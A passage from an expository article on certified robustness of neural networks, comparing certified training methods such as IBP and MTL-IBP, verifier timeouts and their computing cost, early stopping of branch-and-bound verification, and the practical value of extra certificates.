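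Each of the 18 timeouts counts for 1.7 percentage points on the benchmark, but they represent very different numbers of test images. The wide network at 2/255 had 1,433 timeouts, so each of its three benchmark timeouts represents about 478 images, or 0.8 points of certified accuracy averaged over the six networks. The wide network at 8/255 had 132, so each of its three represents 44 images, or 0.07 points. The benchmark therefore overstates the average gain from one extra proof by a factor of 2 for the first network and 23 for the second.

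### What certified training does to a network

The undecided shares are this small because certified training makes networks easier to verify. The leading methods build on interval bound propagation (IBP), the same interval arithmetic that gave the loosest bound in the hand-worked example. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, explain how it works:

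1. For each training image, the program passes the whole box of permitted inputs through the network. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b turns a box with centre c and half-width r into one with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU layer applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval.
2. The last layer gives a lower bound on the margin over every rival class.
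3. The training loss uses these lower bounds instead of the actual margins, so it is never below the true worst-case loss in the box.
4. Gradient descent changes the weights to reduce this loss. The radius starts at 0 and grows to its final value over many passes through the data, because training is otherwise unstable.

Suppose the score of class B in the hand-worked network is w·a₁ + 0.5. The interval bound on the margin is then 0.5 − 2w. Reducing w from its original value of 1 to 0.2 raises this bound from −1.5 to 0.1, which proves robustness without a split. But the true minimum of the margin is 0.5 for both values of w, so the network has become easier to verify without becoming more robust. It is also less flexible, because its first hidden neuron has only a fifth of its former influence. In a real network, many such restrictions together reduce accuracy.

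Newer methods restrict the network less by combining intervals with adversarial attacks. SABR runs an attack to find a bad point in the box, then computes intervals only for a smaller box around that point. MTL-IBP, which Kaulen used for the six competition networks, mixes two losses:

L = α · L_IBP + (1 − α) · L_attack.

The mixture is pure interval training at α = 1 and adversarial training at α = 0. Neither SABR's loss nor the mixture is a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this is harmless because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

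*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared training methods on the CNN-7 architecture, using the verifier MN-BaB with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows its CIFAR-10 results. EDAC is a strong adversarial training method, and "attack fails" is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

| Training and radius | Standard accuracy | Attack fails | Certified accuracy |
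|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.27% | – | – |
| EDAC, 2/255 | 89.18% | 72.42% | about 0% |
| IBP, 2/255 | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| EDAC, 8/255 | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0% |
| IBP, 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

Compared with ordinary training, MTL-IBP loses 12 percentage points of standard accuracy at the smaller radius and 37 at the larger. On handwritten digits at radius 0.1, it loses 0.3 points.

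The table also contains the best argument for better verifiers. The EDAC networks are more accurate than the MTL-IBP networks and resist attacks more often, but almost none of their images are certified. A perfect verifier could certify up to 72% of the images at 2/255 and 42% at 8/255, more than MTL-IBP could reach at either radius. The true shares may be lower, because the attacks may have missed adversarial examples. If a verifier did reach these limits, certified training would be a poor choice for these two settings. The figure of "about 0%" certified is rough, because it rests on MN-BaB certifying none of the first ten images, which is compatible with a true share of up to 26%.

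So the most a verifier can gain depends on how the network was trained. At 2/255, the gap between the last two columns of the table is 0.1 points for IBP but 3.3 points for MTL-IBP. Mao and colleagues also found that, at small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy are those whose interval bounds are furthest from the exact ones. These networks need a strong verifier to show how robust they are. The standard CNN-7 in the 2026 competition continues this trend at 2/255. It beats the MTL-IBP network in the table by 4.7 points in standard accuracy and 1.6 points in certified accuracy, but α,β-CROWN left 6.6% of its images undecided.

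### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

On a network with ordinary training, tighter relaxations prove more images robust. But training with interval bounds often produces higher certified robustness than training with CROWN or DeepZ, two tighter linear relaxations, even though loose intervals restrict the network heavily. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) examines why this happens.

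*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) summarises an explanation by Jovanović, Lee and their colleagues for why gradient descent has difficulty finding good weights with tighter relaxations. The training loss under these relaxations can jump, has sharp bends, and reacts strongly to small changes in the weights.

CROWN's lower line can cause a jump because its slope switches from 0 to 1 when a neuron's upper limit u reaches the absolute value of its lower limit l. For a neuron with l = −1 whose output counts in favour of the correct class, the lower line is flat at u = 0.99, so the neuron contributes at least 0 to the margin. At u = 1 the slope becomes 1, and the guaranteed contribution drops to −1. The gradient just before the switch does not reflect this drop. Interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of 0 in both cases.

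Gaussian loss smoothing aims to make tight relaxations usable in training. It replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to them. If the loss jumps from 0 to 1 when a weight passes some threshold, the average rises gradually as the weight approaches it, so gradient descent can respond before the weight crosses the threshold. Mao and colleagues cite this work but still describe interval bounds as the most effective choice. A tighter bound therefore may not help to train better networks, even if it proves more images robust after training.

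### Gains from training and gains from verification

The next table compares the changes in certified accuracy from better training with the most a perfect verifier could add, both in percentage points. The first three rows are calculated from published accuracies. "Retuned SABR" is the difference between SABR's result in CTBENCH and the closest comparison that Kaulen and colleagues give after searching for better settings.

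| Change | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP to MTL-IBP, as first published | +10.4 | +0.5 | +8.2 |
| IBP to MTL-IBP, in CTBENCH | +8.4 | +0.1 | +7.9 |
| Retuned SABR | +0.8 | −1.1 | +6.5 |
| Perfect verifier, 2026 CNN-7 | at most 6.6 | at most 1.3 | at most 2.4 |
| Perfect verifier, 2026 wide CNN-7 | at most 14.3 | at most 1.3 | at most 4.0 |

On TinyImageNet, better settings for an existing training method raised certified accuracy by more than a perfect verifier could for either competition network. At radius 8/255, a tighter verifier would gain little because most uncertified images are misclassified or have known adversarial examples. Better training offers little there too, as moving from IBP to MTL-IBP barely changed certified accuracy.

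The first two rows differ because many papers compared a well-tuned new method with a weaker version of the old one. Mao and colleagues tuned every method, used the same verifier for each, and corrected faults in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network. On handwritten digits at radius 0.3, the best newer method's lead over IBP fell from 0.52 percentage points to 0.15.

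Certified accuracy alone is also not enough to compare training methods, because their settings trade it against standard accuracy. Retuned SABR lost 1.1 points of certified accuracy at 8/255 but gained 3.4 points of standard accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other candidate is better on one accuracy and at least as good on the other. For each method and data set, they tried 300 combinations of settings, used fast incomplete verification during the search, and ran α,β-CROWN only on some of the best networks.

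This search also improved older methods. CROWN-IBP, from 2020, reached 76.33% standard and 60.94% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 67.60% and 57.11% in CTBENCH. Its certified accuracy rose 3.8 points without a new training method. On the seven small networks in the Clip-and-Verify experiments, cutting planes, BICCOS and clipping together gained 4.5 points over β-CROWN. The networks differ, so this comparison shows only that the two gains are similar in size.

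Pruning a trained network can also raise its certified accuracy. In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) report that removing less important weights and retraining raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 8.2% with certified training and 24.5% with adversarial training. Removing weights makes |W|r smaller, so the intervals grow more slowly from layer to layer, and it can leave fewer unstable neurons to split.

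But gains from training are easier to overstate. Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's common practice of choosing settings on the test images. When they chose settings on held-out training images instead, every resulting front at 2/255 was worse. A verifier's extra proofs on a fixed network avoid this problem, because each proof holds however the developers chose the settings, and the extra proofs leave standard accuracy unchanged.

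### The computing cost of one more certificate

The 2,994 timeouts on the six competition networks used about 832 hours of computing and produced no answers. Suppose a new verifier retries only these undecided images, with the same limit of L seconds. If it proves a share p of them in an average of t seconds each and times out on the rest, the time spent per extra certificate is

t + L · (1 − p)/p.

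The table uses L = 1,000 and assumes t = 500. Its last two columns give the resulting gain in certified accuracy, in percentage points, for two of the CIFAR-10 networks.

| Share of undecided images proved | Time per extra certificate | Gain, wide CNN-7 at 2/255 | Gain, CNN-7 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27.6 hours | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 5.4 hours | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 1.25 hours | 2.87 | 0.27 |
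| 50% | 25 minutes | 7.17 | 0.67 |

Failed runs account for nearly all the time in the first two rows. At 5%, each new certificate takes 500 seconds of successful computing and 19,000 seconds of timeouts. That comes to about $12 at $2.176 an hour, the price König assumed for a machine with a graphics processor. Making the successful runs twice as fast would save only 250 of the 19,500 seconds.

A shorter time limit reduces this waste. Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100 and found the same Pareto fronts, so the same networks came out best. At radius 2/255, total verification time fell by about 85%, from 1,311 hours to 208 for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 for SABR. The paper describes the general saving as more than an order of magnitude, but these two examples show a factor of six to seven. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds.

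A short time limit is reasonable for comparing training methods, because all the networks lose some certificates. It is less suitable for a final certification, where every lost certificate lowers the reported figure. It may also favour smaller networks, as Kaulen and colleagues note about their own tests of other architectures, which used a limit of 300 seconds.

### Stopping runs that are unlikely to finish

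A verifier can also set a separate time limit for each run. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) train a random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees, to predict which runs will time out. Every 10 seconds, it estimates the probability that the run will still be unsolved at the 600-second limit, based on the state of the search, including the current bounds, the number of unstable neurons, the depth of the search tree and the share of branches already proved. If the probability exceeds 99%, the verifier stops and returns "unknown".

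The method cut running time by an average of 64% in tests on recorded runs of three verifiers. The table shows some of the results for α,β-CROWN, with totals calculated from the published figures.

| Benchmark | Full runs | With early stopping | Solved in full runs | Solved instances lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 41.9 h | 1.9 h | 251 | 0 |
| Marabou | 51.7 h | 2.5 h | 193 | 1 |
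| Oval21 | 50.5 h | 7.6 h | 210 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.7 h | 4.9 h | 361 | 1 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.3 h | 1.0 h | 979 | 10 |
| All 11 benchmarks | 325.8 h | 71.4 h | 5,785 | 17 |

Without early stopping, the 249 unsolved instances on the vision transformers took nearly all the time. With it, they took less than half a minute each on average, so the program could usually detect a failing run within its first few checks. Over all the benchmarks, early stopping cut α,β-CROWN's running time by 78% and its number of solved instances by 0.3%. By comparison, clipping's speedups of 1.16 and 1.37 on the lsnc benchmark correspond to time savings of 14% and 27%.

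The method is a bad idea when the verifier rarely fails, as on the small convolutional network. α,β-CROWN had failed on only one of that network's 980 instances, so the program had almost no timeouts to learn from. Using it saved about 16 minutes but lost ten solved instances. VeriNet, another of the three verifiers, lost eight of its 176 solved instances on the Marabou benchmark.

The reported savings also leave out the computing time needed to produce the training data. For each prediction, the program had been trained on full runs from four fifths of the same benchmark. Someone certifying 10,000 images would first have to run perhaps 1,000 of them to the limit. If the program then saved 78% on the other 9,000, the overall saving would be about 70%. A new version of the verifier might need new training runs, because its bounds and search trees would differ.

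Early stopping is riskier when comparing two verifiers. The 0.3% loss is about as large as the gain from adding clipping to BICCOS on the seven small networks, which was four more certified images out of 1,400. If early stopping affected one verifier more than the other, it could hide such a gain or create a false one.

### Where an extra certificate matters in practice

Kaulen justifies the competition benchmark by arguing that verification has become a bottleneck. He thinks better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computing. The example of the wide CNN-7 at 2/255 supports this view, because too many of its images remain undecided to rank it against the narrower network. In the 2026 study of training methods, Kaulen and colleagues recommend developing networks that take little computing to verify, instead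 of using ever longer time limits to gain a few more certificates. Both arguments are reasons to prefer a verifier that proves the same images much faster over one that proves a few more images at the end of a 1,000-second run.

The network's accuracy and the range of changes covered both limit what a certificate for an image classifier is worth. The TinyImageNet networks in the competition misclassify more than 58% of their test images. The two vision transformers have only two or three layers and reach about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10. One competition benchmark, MetaRoom, covers camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Even a radius of 8/255 excludes many ordinary changes, because shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change the values along sharp edges by far more than that.

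Mao and colleagues tested whether certified training helps with changes that the certificates do not cover. They ran digit classifiers on images with 15 kinds of corruption absent from training. Certified training gave higher accuracy than ordinary training on many of them, but much lower accuracy on others, and it failed on changes in brightness. Networks with higher certified accuracy were not consistently more accurate on the corrupted images. A few more certificates at a small radius are therefore poor evidence that a classifier will be more accurate in bad lighting or with a dirty lens.

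Certified accuracy on a test set is only an estimate of certified accuracy on new images. With 10,000 test images and a certified accuracy of 66%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points. A verifier that adds 0.3 points certifies 30 more test images, but it hardly changes what a user can expect on new ones.

Extra proofs matter more when a single property has to hold over a whole region. An undecided image lowers a classifier's certified accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, but one undecided region can leave a controller without any guarantee. In the competition's cersyve benchmark, for example, verifiers check whether a safety condition holds for every state in a control system's permitted range. In the Clip-and-Verify experiments, only the tightest variant proved a drone controller stable over the larger region. Such a proof applies to a real drone only to the extent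 that the model of the drone is accurate. In the competition's lsnc benchmark, that model is a small neural network that approximates the drone's equations of motion.
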